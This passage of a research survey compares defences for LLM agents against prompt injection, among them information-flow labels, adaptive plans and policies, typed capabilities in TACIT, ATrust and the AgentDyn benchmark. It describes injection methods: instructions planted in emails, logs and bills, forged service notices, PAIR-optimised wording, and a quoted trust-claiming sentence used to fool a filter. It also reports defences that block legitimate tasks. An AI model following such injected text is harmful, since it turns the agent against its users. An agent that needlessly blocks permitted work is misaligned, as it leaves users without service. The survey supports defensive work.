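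Kolluri and colleagues illustrate endorsement with an email listing ten to-do items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent can do all ten by itself. The endorsement counts as one intervention, so the task adds 1 to the approval load instead of 10, and the task counts as a success from TCR@1 upwards instead of only from TCR@10. Endorsement is unnecessary when the user only wants to know what an email says, because Prudentia can read it without asking if no consequential action will follow.

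The next table gives the results on AgentDojo without attacks. Each cell shows TCR@0, followed by the approval load in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% (59.4) | 38.4% (39.4) | 50.3% (7.8) | 42.5% (23.8) |
| o3-mini | 24.3% (48.2) | 35.5% (32.4) | 50.1% (18.8) | 59.1% (16.4) |
| o4-mini | 32.8% (48.6) | 42.5% (34.6) | 53.2% (36.8) | 59.4% (19.2) |
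| GPT-5 | 35.1% (52.0) | 43.4% (40.4) | 57.1% (41.3) | 72.7% (7.3) |

Adding labels to the ordinary agent reduced its approval load by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks it completed, because the labels only determined when the agent had to ask for approval. Kolluri and colleagues' headline figures for Prudentia come from the two mid-sized reasoning models. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 9 percentage points more tasks without approvals than FIDES did, and with o4-mini its approval load was 1.9 times lower.

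Of the other two models, Prudentia worked much better with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, it did worse than FIDES on both measures, and with unlimited approvals it completed 61.4% of tasks, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary agent. With GPT-5, its approval load was less than a fifth of FIDES's. It completed 72.7% of tasks with no approvals, while the ordinary agent completed 72.3% with unlimited approvals. On these tasks, a strong model that was given the rules could follow them with essentially no loss in task completion. This is the best evidence for the case, and it may well hold for current models, which have improved since GPT-5. Some of Prudentia's performance may come from its instructions, which are much longer than the ordinary agent's and include worked examples.

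Prudentia also needs more computation. With GPT-4o, an office task cost an average of 1.0 cents for the ordinary agent with labels, 1.7 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. With o4-mini, Prudentia averaged 7.9 turns to finish a banking task, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary agent with labels. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't yet tried to reduce this computation, and a few cents is cheap if it saves somebody an interruption.

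Prudentia also did well on WASP, a benchmark in which a browser agent works on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites that contain injected instructions. It needed no approvals with any of four models, while the ordinary agent needed between 1.0 and 3.7 per task. No attack on Prudentia succeeded, and its utility under attack was higher than the ordinary agent's in seven of eight settings and equal in the other. The ordinary agent often lost track of its task after reading the injected text. But the user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the agent to read what strangers wrote. The results therefore show that hiding text doesn't make an agent less useful when it doesn't need the text. This is a much easier test than AgentDojo.

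The argument from approvals also depends on what Prudentia is compared with. Kolluri and colleagues compare it with an agent that asks about every consequential action. An owner who is willing to let an unrestricted agent run without asking saves no approvals by adding labels, so for that owner the old comparison, TCR@0 against TCR@∞, is the right one. Approvals can also catch mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that a policy check can't catch an agent that misread the request, so a company that relies on approvals for this can't drop all the ones that the labels make unnecessary for security.

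### Who writes the labels and policies

The guarantees hold only if the labels are right, and the experiments made correct labeling easy. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so to get a clear baseline, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Kolluri and colleagues adopted the same security policies. But a real developer doesn't have a list of where attacks will appear. If the developer marks a wiki as trusted and forgets that contractors can edit it, an instruction planted there passes every check. Marking too much as untrusted makes the agent keep asking for approvals it doesn't need.

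Some labels can come from existing information. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, and trusting the sender's address once the mail server has authenticated it. The developer writes a small piece of code around each tool to attach the labels. Deciding how finely to label is harder, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats it as an open problem. It mentions the option of labeling web text by the site it came from. On Reddit, though, a stranger's post and the button beneath it come from the same site. For the WASP tests, Kolluri and colleagues had to label them separately, marking user-written text as untrusted and the site's own elements as trusted.

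Ordinary users are unlikely to label their data for trust themselves. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. None offered such labels, while 15 asked for approval at runtime and 14 let users write policies. They attribute the absence of labels to the effort involved and to a mismatch with how people think about their data. In May, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). This leaves the labelling to developers, who are better placed to do it than users.

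Policies can be wrong too. A single rule for all data is easy to inspect but crude. Some newer systems use more detailed rules for each tool, but *SPA* (2026) points out that their guarantees then depend on every rule being correct and complete. Having a model write the rules doesn't yet solve this. Wang and colleagues cite a system whose model-written rules missed nearly three in ten of the necessary constraints (70.96% recall). Many products let users write policies in plain English, but these constrain the agent no more firmly than any other rule in a prompt.

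An experiment by Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, shows that the wrong policies can block a lot of legitimate work and still let many attacks through. They set up FIDES in two ways with Microsoft's toolkit and ran it on 20 simulated corporate workflows that included attacks. In permissive comparison runs, agents completed 90% to 92.5% of the tasks, and 30% to 39.5% of the attacks succeeded. With the FIDES policies in force, agents completed only 36% to 46% of the tasks, and 26% to 35% of the attacks still succeeded. The policies didn't cover what these workflows required, such as sending a document to one exact recipient or making a payment only once.

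The policies for APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues' own system, did cover those requirements. APPA completed 87% to 91% of the tasks, and no attack succeeded. This doesn't show that APPA is the better mechanism, since the same people wrote the policies for both systems and the corresponding author works for a vendor, Archestra. Comparing APPA with reduced versions of itself is more informative. When APPA blocks an action, it lists the permitted ways forward, such as getting a ruling from someone with authority over that one action. Without these lists, utility with one of the models fell from 88% to 35%, although still no attack succeeded. How much a limit reduces an agent's usefulness seems to depend in large part on what the agent can do after it has been refused.

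The last assumption is that approvers are attentive. Kolluri and colleagues ran their tests without human approvers and assumed that a person would approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one. They acknowledge that people who see too many requests begin to approve them without looking, which is a reason to want fewer requests. But an endorsement may take more care than an approval. Someone who approves an action sees the specific action, such as a payment to a named account. Someone who endorses an email has to notice anything in it that could mislead a model, including white text on a white background. If they miss it, the agent treats the attacker's instruction as trusted and may carry it out without asking again. Approval load measures only the number of requests, not how much care each one takes or how often people get it wrong.

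### When labels spread between agents

These experiments each used one main agent. When several agents work together, they also pass labels to each other, and restrictions can build up across the system. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this "label creep" to measure how much a better arrangement of the agents can reduce it.

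The simulation contains no language model. A task is a random network of tool calls, 20 in most of the experiments, in which some calls need the results of others. Certain calls produce sensitive data. An agent that makes such a call, or receives anything from an agent already labelled sensitive, is labelled sensitive itself and stays that way. Gregory and colleagues measure the loss as

L = (calls that introduce sensitive data or run under a sensitive label) / (all calls)

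This is a proxy for lost utility, because sensitive calls are the ones a policy might block. A real policy would allow many of them, so L is more useful for comparing arrangements than for estimating how many tasks would fail.

Arrangements with more direct connections lost less. When all communication goes through a central coordinator, the coordinator is soon labeled sensitive and passes that label on to agents that didn't need the data. With five agents and four sensitive calls, this star arrangement lost about 5 percentage points more than an ideal one, in which agents are connected only where the task requires it. A ring lost about 3 points more than the ideal. Across the nine fixed arrangements, the rank correlation between the share of possible connections present and the loss was as strong as −0.96.

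Using more agents also reduced the loss, because each one has its own context and isolates its data from the rest. But somebody has to monitor the connections, and if every agent can talk to every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. Sparser random networks did nearly as well as fully connected ones with far fewer connections.

The loss also fell in every arrangement when Gregory and colleagues gave the sensitive tools to particular agents instead of scattering them at random. A company could do this by having one banking agent make all the calls that return financial data. However, the ideal arrangement gained the most, so the gap between it and the ordinary ones widened. A company that isolates its banking tools but still sends every message through a coordinator loses part of the benefit.

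Even the ideal arrangement of agents had losses, because some tool calls need sensitive results to work. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to remove a label from data that is safe to release. Their simulation did not include it.

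## The case for limits that adjust to the task

When a user endorses an email in Prudentia, a limit changes mid-task. Some researchers want to make such changes routine. They think an interface can widen when a task requires it and narrow again afterwards, as long as the changes follow checkable rules, so designers don't have to choose between an open interface and a narrow one.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, set out a general architecture for such an agent in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*. It is a position paper that relies on reasoning rather than experiments.

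### Changing the plan and the policy

Xiang and colleagues distinguish an agent's plan from its policy. The plan describes how the agent might complete the task, and the policy specifies what it may do along the way. If e is one step, made up of an action with its inputs and outputs, the policy is a function π such that

π(e) = 1 if the agent may take the step in the current context

Many different plans can satisfy one policy, so an agent can often change its plan without gaining any new permission.

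The system has four components. The orchestrator, usually a language model, writes a plan and a policy from the user's request. The approver, usually another model, reviews both and can consult the user. The executor, also a model, turns the plan into concrete actions, such as a tool call with its arguments. The enforcer, which can be an ordinary program, checks each action against the policy and either allows it or returns a refusal to the executor. After a result or a refusal, the orchestrator may propose a new plan or policy, which the approver also reviews.

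Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to run a project's tests and fix the ones that fail. The developer can easily outline the steps beforehand: run the tests, read the failure log, change the code and run the tests again. But the right change depends on what is in the log. One failure may come from an off-by-one error, and another from two processes interfering with each other, which requires restructuring the code. Each fix can also change which tests fail next.

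A fixed plan could include branches for different errors. Xiang and colleagues think this helps only with a few foreseeable failures, because nobody can list all the errors in advance. Branches also let an attacker choose which branch the agent takes by altering the data that the choice depends on.

Permissions may have to change along with the plan. In another of their examples, a service crashes only in production, and the evidence is in a log file that the agent's original policy didn't cover. Until the agent has read that file, it can't tell which parts of the code it needs to see. The builder could let it read everything from the start, but then a hijacked agent could read everything too.

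A single rule for all tasks can be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Xiang and colleagues discuss a rule for AgentDojo's payment tool that requires the recipient to come from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment, because the account number is only in the bill. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, the rule allows any amount, including an inflated price from a web page that an attacker has edited.

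AgentDojo contains few tasks that would reveal these problems. According to a count cited by Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of its 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy. Prudentia's good results on AgentDojo are therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on tasks like fixing the tests.

### Why the judge sees only structured inputs

The main objection to this architecture is that anyone who can write to the failure log can influence the plan, whereas outside text could not add a step to a fixed plan. Xiang and colleagues concede that they give up this guarantee, and they treat telling good changes from malicious ones as the central research question.

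A program can check whether a new step would write outside the project's folder, but it can't easily determine whether a change serves the user's purpose. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that requests last week's sales from a billing service at `/v1/invoices` and gets an error because the service has retired that address. The agent proposes to use `/v2/invoices/search` instead. A program can detect that the address has changed, but it can't determine whether the new one is the official replacement or a risky new source of data. They conclude that some of these decisions need a language model.

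A model that reads the raw error message or web page could fall for the same injection as the agent. Xiang and colleagues make this criticism of Progent, a defence in which a model updates the policy after reading unrestricted tool results. In their own design, the judge would receive only a typed record of the steps so far and the proposed change to the plan, and would decide only whether to accept that change. An instruction in the log to approve everything would then not reach the judge as raw text. Researchers would also have an easier problem, because they could train a model to make one kind of decision about one kind of input instead of training it to resist every possible text.

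Xiang and colleagues also propose that a model write a check for a single step. If a user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the model could write a short program that accepts only a number, and only from the revenue cell of the right table. The program would ignore the page's paragraphs, including injected ones. In effect, the agent would get a typed interface made for that step, so the designer wouldn't have to foresee the request. An attacker who can edit the cell could still supply a false number.

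Structured inputs protect the judge from direct instructions, but they don't stop an attacker from producing a change that looks reasonable. For example, an attacker could forge a notice that the billing service has moved to an address the attacker owns. The agent would then propose much the same kind of change as it would after a genuine notice, and the judge would have little basis for telling them apart. Xiang and colleagues raise a similar concern about DRIFT, a defence that removes suspicious text before its judge decides, but their own proposal doesn't clearly avoid the problem.

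Even a perfect judge would sometimes need to ask someone. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a bug report that tells developers to download and run a script to reproduce the fault. Running the script is relevant to the task, but the script could also steal passwords. The researchers would have the user or the organisation decide, preferably at the start of the task or through preferences learned from earlier tasks, because frequent questions would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

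This architecture still guarantees any rule that a program enforces and no update can relax. If the builder prevents the orchestrator from changing the rule "never write outside the project's folder", the rule holds even if every model is fooled. The architecture can't guarantee that an approved change serves the user, only make it more or less likely. Xiang and colleagues accept this and aim to make simple attacks fail and successful ones hard to carry out. They point out that human assistants sometimes fall for phishing emails too, but don't follow obviously malicious instructions from a stranger's social media post.

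### From natural language to fixed routines

An agent may also narrow its interface to save money. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, describe a "trilemma" between three properties of communication between agents:

- Versatility means that agents can exchange many kinds of messages.
- Efficiency means that exchanging them costs little in computing and network use.
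- Portability means that supporting the format takes little programming work.

A standard banking interface is portable, but agents can use it only to exchange banking data. The formats for the Semantic Web, a project to make web data readable by machines, can describe almost anything, but programmers have to build each vocabulary into their agents. Natural language is versatile and requires little programming, but running a model for every message is expensive.

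The Agora protocol lets agents change formats according to how often they need an exchange. For very common exchanges, they use existing standards and code written by people. For less common ones, they agree on a structured format, and their models can write code to handle it. They use natural language for rare requests, to negotiate new formats, and when a routine fails. A plain-text "protocol document" describes each agreed format. Agents identify the document by its hash, a short code computed from the text, so each can confirm that it has the same version.

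In one demonstration, one agent managed bookings for guided tours in London and another supplied weather forecasts. They began in natural language, at an average cost of $0.020 per exchange. They then negotiated a format in which the request contains a place and a date, and the reply contains the temperature, the precipitation and one of four conditions: sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy. Each agent wrote a routine to handle its own side. The negotiation and the code together cost $0.043, so the new format paid for itself by the third exchange. The format has no option for fog, so on a foggy day the weather agent would have to choose the closest condition or go back to natural language.

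A larger demonstration had 85 assistants and 15 agents offering services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food delivery. Handling 1,000 requests cost $36.23 when the agents used only natural language and $7.67 with Agora, a saving of 79%. The agents made fewer calls to language models as they accumulated and shared protocol documents. The prices are from 2024, so the percentage matters more than the dollar amounts. The saving also depends on repetition, as it did for the ServiceNow agents that kept notes. If every request were new, the agents would pay to negotiate formats they never used again.

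A protocol document also specifies the format of the agents' messages, which an outside program needs in order to check them. A program can't interpret plain text by itself, but once somebody turns the document into code, that code can reject any weather report without a valid temperature.

The demonstrations measured costs and did not include attackers. While both sides use ordinary routines, there is no language model for an injected instruction to influence, so the format of those messages can be guaranteed. The guarantee lapses when the agents return to natural language, and a hostile agent could cause that by sending a reply that makes the routine fail. Negotiation is risky too, because a model reads the other side's text and may write code based on it. A matching hash shows that both agents have the same document, but not that the document is harmless. The models may negotiate safely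 and write correct code, but neither is guaranteed.

### Free-form code with checked effects

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the programming language to limit what an agent can do without fixing its plan in advance. Their system, TACIT, lets an agent write a program, read the result and write a different program in response. Before each program runs, a compiler, the software that translates it into a form the computer can run, checks what the program could do.

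TACIT uses Scala 3, a language that Odersky designed. In this setting, a capability is a value in a program that gives access to something, such as a file or a network connection. Scala's types can record which capabilities a function may use. For example, a function that takes some text and writes it to the file f has the type

`String ->{f} Unit`

where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. A function of type `String -> String` takes text and returns text without using any capabilities. Programmers call such a function pure. It can count the words in a document, but it can't print, save or send them.

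The compiler only checks whether a script could use a capability it shouldn't have, and doesn't have to predict whether the script will actually leak a document. This test is stricter, so it may also reject some harmless programs.

In Odersky and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to compare classified contracts and summarise what has changed. The agent runs on a cloud model that must not see the contracts. The agent can read from a document database, write to one output file, and use a program that compares two texts. It can also use a second language model, which the company trusts with the contracts. The second model has no tools and no memory of earlier requests.

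The database returns each contract in a container of type `Classified`. The agent's code can pass the container around but can't open it. To work on the contents, the code has to call the `map` method, which accepts only pure functions and puts the result into another sealed container. The agent can write a program that pairs up the contracts, finds the differences, has the second model summarise them and saves the sealed summary. The compiler rejects, before it runs, any program that would print a contract or write it to an unapproved file from inside `map`, because that requires a capability a pure function can't have.

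When the program prints the summary, the user sees the text, while the agent sees only `Classified(****)`. As in Willison's two-model design, a hidden instruction can spoil the summary but can't reach the model that writes the programs.

Access can also be temporary. An agent can request access to a folder for one block of code, and the access ends when the block finishes. If the code would keep the access by including it in the block's result, the compiler rejects that too. The agent's access can grow and shrink during a task under automatically checked rules.

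Odersky and colleagues tested this with a software project that included a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 injection attacks and added 11 prompts in which the user tried to obtain the secrets, for 131 trials per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11 when the secrets were ordinary text. Neither model leaked any when the secrets were sealed.

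The agents still did useful work with the sealed secrets, such as summarising a classified incident report and anonymising employee reviews. Under attack, Sonnet completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks when the secrets were sealed and 83.3% when they were unsealed. MiniMax completed 90.0% sealed and 88.3% unsealed. Odersky and colleagues warn that Sonnet's large gain may be an artefact, because in the unsealed runs Sonnet often exceeded its turn or time limit and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

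The agents lost little performance by writing in Scala when there were no attacks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. But the airline and shop tools returned their records unsealed, so the customer-service results show that models can write typed code but don't show whether they can complete the tasks without reading the data.

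The researchers also adapted AgentDojo, and much of the data in their version was sealed. Only one of 1,926 attack trials counted as a success for the attacker, because the agent quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's recommendation. But in utility results apparently measured under attack, TACIT with OpenAI's o4-mini-high completed only 52.9% of the office tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks. CaMeL, a design that fixes the plan in advance, completed 81.4% and 68.6%. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems comparable, but with this model TACIT scored lower in all four environments. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored higher in two and lower in two. Being able to change the plan evidently doesn't help much if the agent can't read the data it needs for planning.

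TACIT retains the strongest guarantee of the designs in this section. Sealed information can't flow to the cloud model or to an unauthorised destination, even if an attacker controls the model. The guarantee depends on the compiler, the supporting software and the second model being trustworthy, and on someone marking the right data as secret. It doesn't cover leaks through timing, such as a program that takes longer when a secret starts with a certain letter. External programs that the agent starts also run outside the type system, so the builder has to restrict them by other means.

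How the agent uses the access it does have is still probabilistic. If it is allowed to write to the summary file, text in an unsealed document could lead it to write something false there, and the program would still pass the type checks.

### Expanding what the agent trusts

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, have a model decide during the task which outside information the agent should rely on. ATrust keeps a record of trusted information, which at first contains only the user's request. After each tool call, a small language model splits the result into separate pieces of information and labels each one as related or unrelated to the task. It makes this decision in light of everything already in the record. ATrust condenses the related pieces and adds them:

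E₀ = q

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ followed by ΔEₜ

Here q is the user's request, Eₜ is the record after step t, and ΔEₜ is the new information. The agent uses the record to choose its next action. The small model doesn't have to detect malicious text, because ATrust leaves out harmless advertisements as well as injected instructions.

In one of Zhang and Lu's examples, a user asks the agent to send Alice everything in a bank account except the amount of the electricity bill. The account holds 1,810 and the bill is 156.90, so Alice should get 1,653.10. The electricity company's page contains the billing form and an injected instruction to enter the user's bank details on a fake website. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injections, removed the whole page. The agent assumed a bill of 100 and sent Alice 1,710, which left too little to pay the actual bill. ATrust removed the instruction but kept the form, and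 the agent sent the right amount.

Zhang and Lu tested ATrust with five models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks and 560 attack cases. AgentDyn's tasks take longer than AgentDojo's and often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions it finds along the way. CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with any of the five models, even without attacks. Each cell in the following table gives the AgentDyn result without a defence, then with ATrust.

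| Model | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% → 43.3% | 37.0% → 46.2% | 50.2% → 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% → 63.3% | 55.5% → 61.1% | 37.8% → 4.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35.0% → 40.0% | 35.5% → 40.1% | 4.6% → 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 18.3% → 53.3% | 15.8% → 53.9% | 14.6% → 4.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.7% → 73.3% | 54.2% → 70.5% | 11.7% → 1.3% |

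These are good results on tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, but some of the improvement probably has little to do with security. Qwen3-Coder gained 35 percentage points even without attacks, perhaps because ATrust removes clutter and repeats the important facts. On AgentDojo's shorter tasks, ATrust lowered the utility of Kimi-K2.5, the strongest of the five models, from 90.1% to 86.9% without attacks and from 82.4% to 77.1% under attack.

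Allowing the record to grow made the agent safer. When Zhang and Lu had the small model compare each result only with the user's original request, the attack success rate on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini rose from 3.6% to 14.0%. Information about the task's progress apparently helped the model detect what didn't belong.

Zhang and Lu's tests are also relevant to Xiang and colleagues' prediction that training a model for one narrow decision can make it more reliable. They trained their small model, which has about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model), on 1,030 examples. When they replaced it with Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters but was not trained for this decision, the attack success rate rose to 35.1%.

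But the small model reads raw outside text, which is the exposure Xiang and colleagues want to avoid. Zhang and Lu tested two attacks designed to get around the defence. The first used an automated method called PAIR to optimise the wording of the injections, and it raised the attack success rate from 3.6% to 8.3%. The second put the sentence "The following information sources are all trusted and useful." in front of each injection and raised the rate to 12.1%, still far below the 50.2% for an agent with no defence. Utility under attack fell from 46.2% to about 38% or 39% in both cases.

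Relevance is also a poor test when the attacker's text concerns the task. An injected demand for bank details stands out in a task about an electricity bill, but a false amount on the bill doesn't. Xiang and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for concentrating on attacks that call for an unrelated action, when a real attacker might change $100 to $1,000. ATrust's low attack success rates may not hold for attacks of this kind. Once a false amount is in the record, the small model uses it to judge everything that follows.

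ATrust doesn't guarantee that injected text will stay out of the record or that the agent will refuse a harmful action. All its protection is probabilistic, and the attack success rates estimate how likely particular attacks are to succeed.

### Persistent attackers and fixed outer limits

A small probability of success matters more when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

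1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At ATrust's 3.6% rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 31% chance of at least one success. At the 12.1% rate with the added sentence, the chance would be about 73%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that rejects one message will probably reject similar ones. But an attacker who finds a message that works can also send it to everyone who uses the same agent.

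Builders can limit the damage by letting the agent change its plan only within an outer limit that nothing in the task can widen. For example, the agent that fixes failing tests could choose which files to edit and in what order, while ordinary code prevents it from writing outside the project or contacting unapproved websites. An attacker who steers the plan could still make the agent change the code badly, which the developer might catch in review, but could not make it send passwords to an unapproved site. Xiang and colleagues favour fixed rules wherever they suffice. Odersky and colleagues suggest adding runtime policies to TACIT's type checks, but leave this to future work.

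The outer limit still has to allow what the task needs. If a test fails because the project requires a new software package, the agent has to download code from outside. If the builder approved the package site in advance, an attacker might get the agent to install a malicious package from it. If not, the agent has to stop and ask the developer.

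## What is lost when the plan is fixed in advance

An agent with a fixed plan can't take a step that it only learns about along the way. Until recently, researchers could say little about how much this limits agents, because only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, their usual benchmark, require a change of plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the rest don't.

One of the other 91 asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file. A planner can tell from the request alone that the agent must read the file and then send money. AgentDojo's tasks take 3.5 steps on average, and its inboxes and web pages don't react to what the agent does, so no email can arrive halfway through with a code to enter. Li and colleagues add that the outside text in AgentDojo rarely contains instructions the agent ought to follow, although the banking tasks that FIDES failed are exceptions. A defence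 can therefore hold an agent to its first plan, ignore most of what the agent reads, and still score well. An agent that failed all six tasks that need replanning would lose only 6.2 percentage points.

Some fixed-plan designs have lost far more than that on AgentDojo, so the inability to replan can't be the only cause. CaMeL, as Li and colleagues describe it, turns the user's request into a program before the agent starts, then makes the agent follow that program under strict information-flow controls. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks when there were no attacks. *AutoDojo* compared ten defences on part of the benchmark and found that CaMeL reduced utility without attacks the most on four of five models. Some of the loss may come from data the planner can't access, or from models that write poor programs. Some may come from the test set-up, since *SecureClaw*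 ran CaMeL through an adapter, and Odersky and colleagues recorded much higher scores for it. It is still uncertain how much utility a fixed plan loses on predictable tasks, and AgentDojo has too few unpredictable tasks to measure the loss on those.

### Sixty tasks that need replanning

Li and colleagues built the AgentDyn benchmark to fill this gap, and Zhang and Lu tested ATrust on it. It has 60 tasks, 20 each in online shopping, everyday errands and managing code on GitHub. Each task is paired with nine or ten attacks, which gives the 560 attack cases. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average. They involve about three applications, compared with 1.4 in AgentDojo, and the agent has 33 tools instead of 20.

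Every task requires replanning, and every task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party that the agent has to follow. For example, a user might ask for another of the shirts she bought last month. At the checkout, the shop asks her to verify her account with a one-time password it has just emailed her. The agent has to open her inbox, although she didn't mention email. It also has to follow an instruction from outside, which defences against prompt injection try to prevent. In other tasks, a web page requires a login to show a document, or GitHub rejects an upload until the agent has downloaded somebody else's changes.

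The next table gives the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a model of its own.

| Design | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

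With only 60 tasks, each task is worth 1.7 points, so Tool Filter and Progent differ by one task when there are no attacks. That gap could be noise, but the drop from 53.3% to 30.0% or less is much too large to be explained that way. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that what matters in practice is high utility without attacks together with a low attack success rate, because attacks are the exception and a system can stop an attacked run and report it to the user.

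CaMeL failed because it wrote its whole program before the shop asked for a password. It scored zero with all twelve models that Li and colleagues tried, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the problem was the design rather than the models' skill. Its attack success rate was also zero, but that is weak evidence of security, because an agent that completes no tasks may also fail to complete the attacker's. *SecureClaw* provides better evidence with an AgentDojo run in which CaMeL completed 195 of 629 tasks under attack and no attack succeeded.

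Tool Filter fixes the set of tools instead of the steps. At the start, it keeps the tools the request seems to need and removes the others. Buying a shirt doesn't seem to require an inbox, so the agent loses access to it, then reaches the checkout and can't fetch the emailed code.

DRIFT makes a plan and sets limits on the arguments of each tool call, but a model can approve departures from the plan while the agent works. This flexibility probably explains why DRIFT kept more than half of the undefended agent's utility. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining loss of utility to DRIFT's continued dependence on the first plan. Li and two of those colleagues also developed DRIFT, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

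Progent fails differently because it has no fixed plan. It writes a policy that grants the agent only the permissions the request seems to need, and updates the policy as the agent works. In *AutoDojo*'s tests on AgentDojo, it lowered utility without attack by at most 7 points. With AgentDyn's larger set of tools, being able to update the policy didn't help much, because the model making the updates often granted the wrong permissions, and the mistakes added up over a long task until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

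### Training the model instead

Meta SecAlign is an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, trained to follow the user's instructions rather than those in outside data, with no change to its interface. It completed as many AgentDyn tasks as undefended GPT-4o, and attacks on it succeeded about a quarter as often. Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical defence.

Meta SecAlign's training lowered the attack success rate of its base model, Llama 3.3 70B, only slightly, from 11.9% to 9.0%, but raised the share of tasks it completed without attacks from 10.0% to 55.0%. Learning to ignore attackers can't explain a gain measured without attacks, so the training probably also made the model better at using tools. The base model's attack success rate may have been low because a model that can barely use its tools is also bad at carrying out an attacker's task. The 8B version of Meta SecAlign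 completed only 5.0% of the tasks without attacks.

No program enforces what Meta SecAlign has learned. Its protection also weakened on the harder benchmark, AgentDyn, where attacks succeeded more than four times as often as the 1.9% rate on AgentDojo.

### Reading the result with care

Li and colleagues chose every task because it needs replanning, so the scores measure how these designs do on open-ended tasks but not how much they would lose in ordinary use. AgentDyn's tasks are also longer than AgentDojo's and offer more tools, and length alone makes a task harder. Undefended GPT-4o completed all of the two-step tasks under attack, but only 23.6% of those with more than ten steps. Finding out how much of the loss comes from the fixed plan would require a set of equally long tasks that an agent could plan in advance.

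Distrust of outside instructions explains part of the lost utility. ProtectAI and PIGuard are filters that remove suspicious text without restricting how the agent plans, yet with GPT-4o they cut utility without attack to 0% and 10.0%, respectively. They evidently removed helpful instructions that looked like injections. A design can fail on AgentDyn because it stops the agent from changing its plan or from acting on what it reads, and some designs do both.

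*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. The agent chooses each step as it goes, and a program checks every tool call against a policy before the call takes effect. The program also records where each value came from. For the shirt, the policy would require the number of any product placed in the cart to match an item in the user's order history. The agent can then open the inbox and use the one-time password. If it follows an instruction in another email to buy diet pills, the program blocks the call because that product's number came from the email. The program also returns the rule that the call broke and where to find an acceptable value.

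With this system, the agent completed more AgentDyn tasks than it did with no defence, and no attack succeeded. This is good evidence that checks by a program don't in themselves cause the losses in the table. But Summers and colleagues used very well-informed policies, which a model wrote separately for each task with some handwritten examples and some human checking. A company would need policies of this quality for requests it has never seen, and the researchers leave automating policy writing to future work.

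The choice of models is another reason for caution, because the main comparison uses GPT-4o and three other models that were no longer new in 2026. Li and colleagues preferred them because newer models have probably been trained on the standard attacks, which would hide the differences between defences. Their appendix also tests newer models, and the losses didn't shrink. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks without a defence or an attack, 28.3% with DRIFT, 16.7% with Progent and none with Tool Filter or CaMeL. GPT-5.1 completed only one task with DRIFT.

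The newer models also had less to gain from a defence. The standard attack succeeded against undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0.9% of cases, and attacks written for AgentDyn's scenarios succeeded in 3.0%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models, so these rates may understate the risk from a determined attacker.

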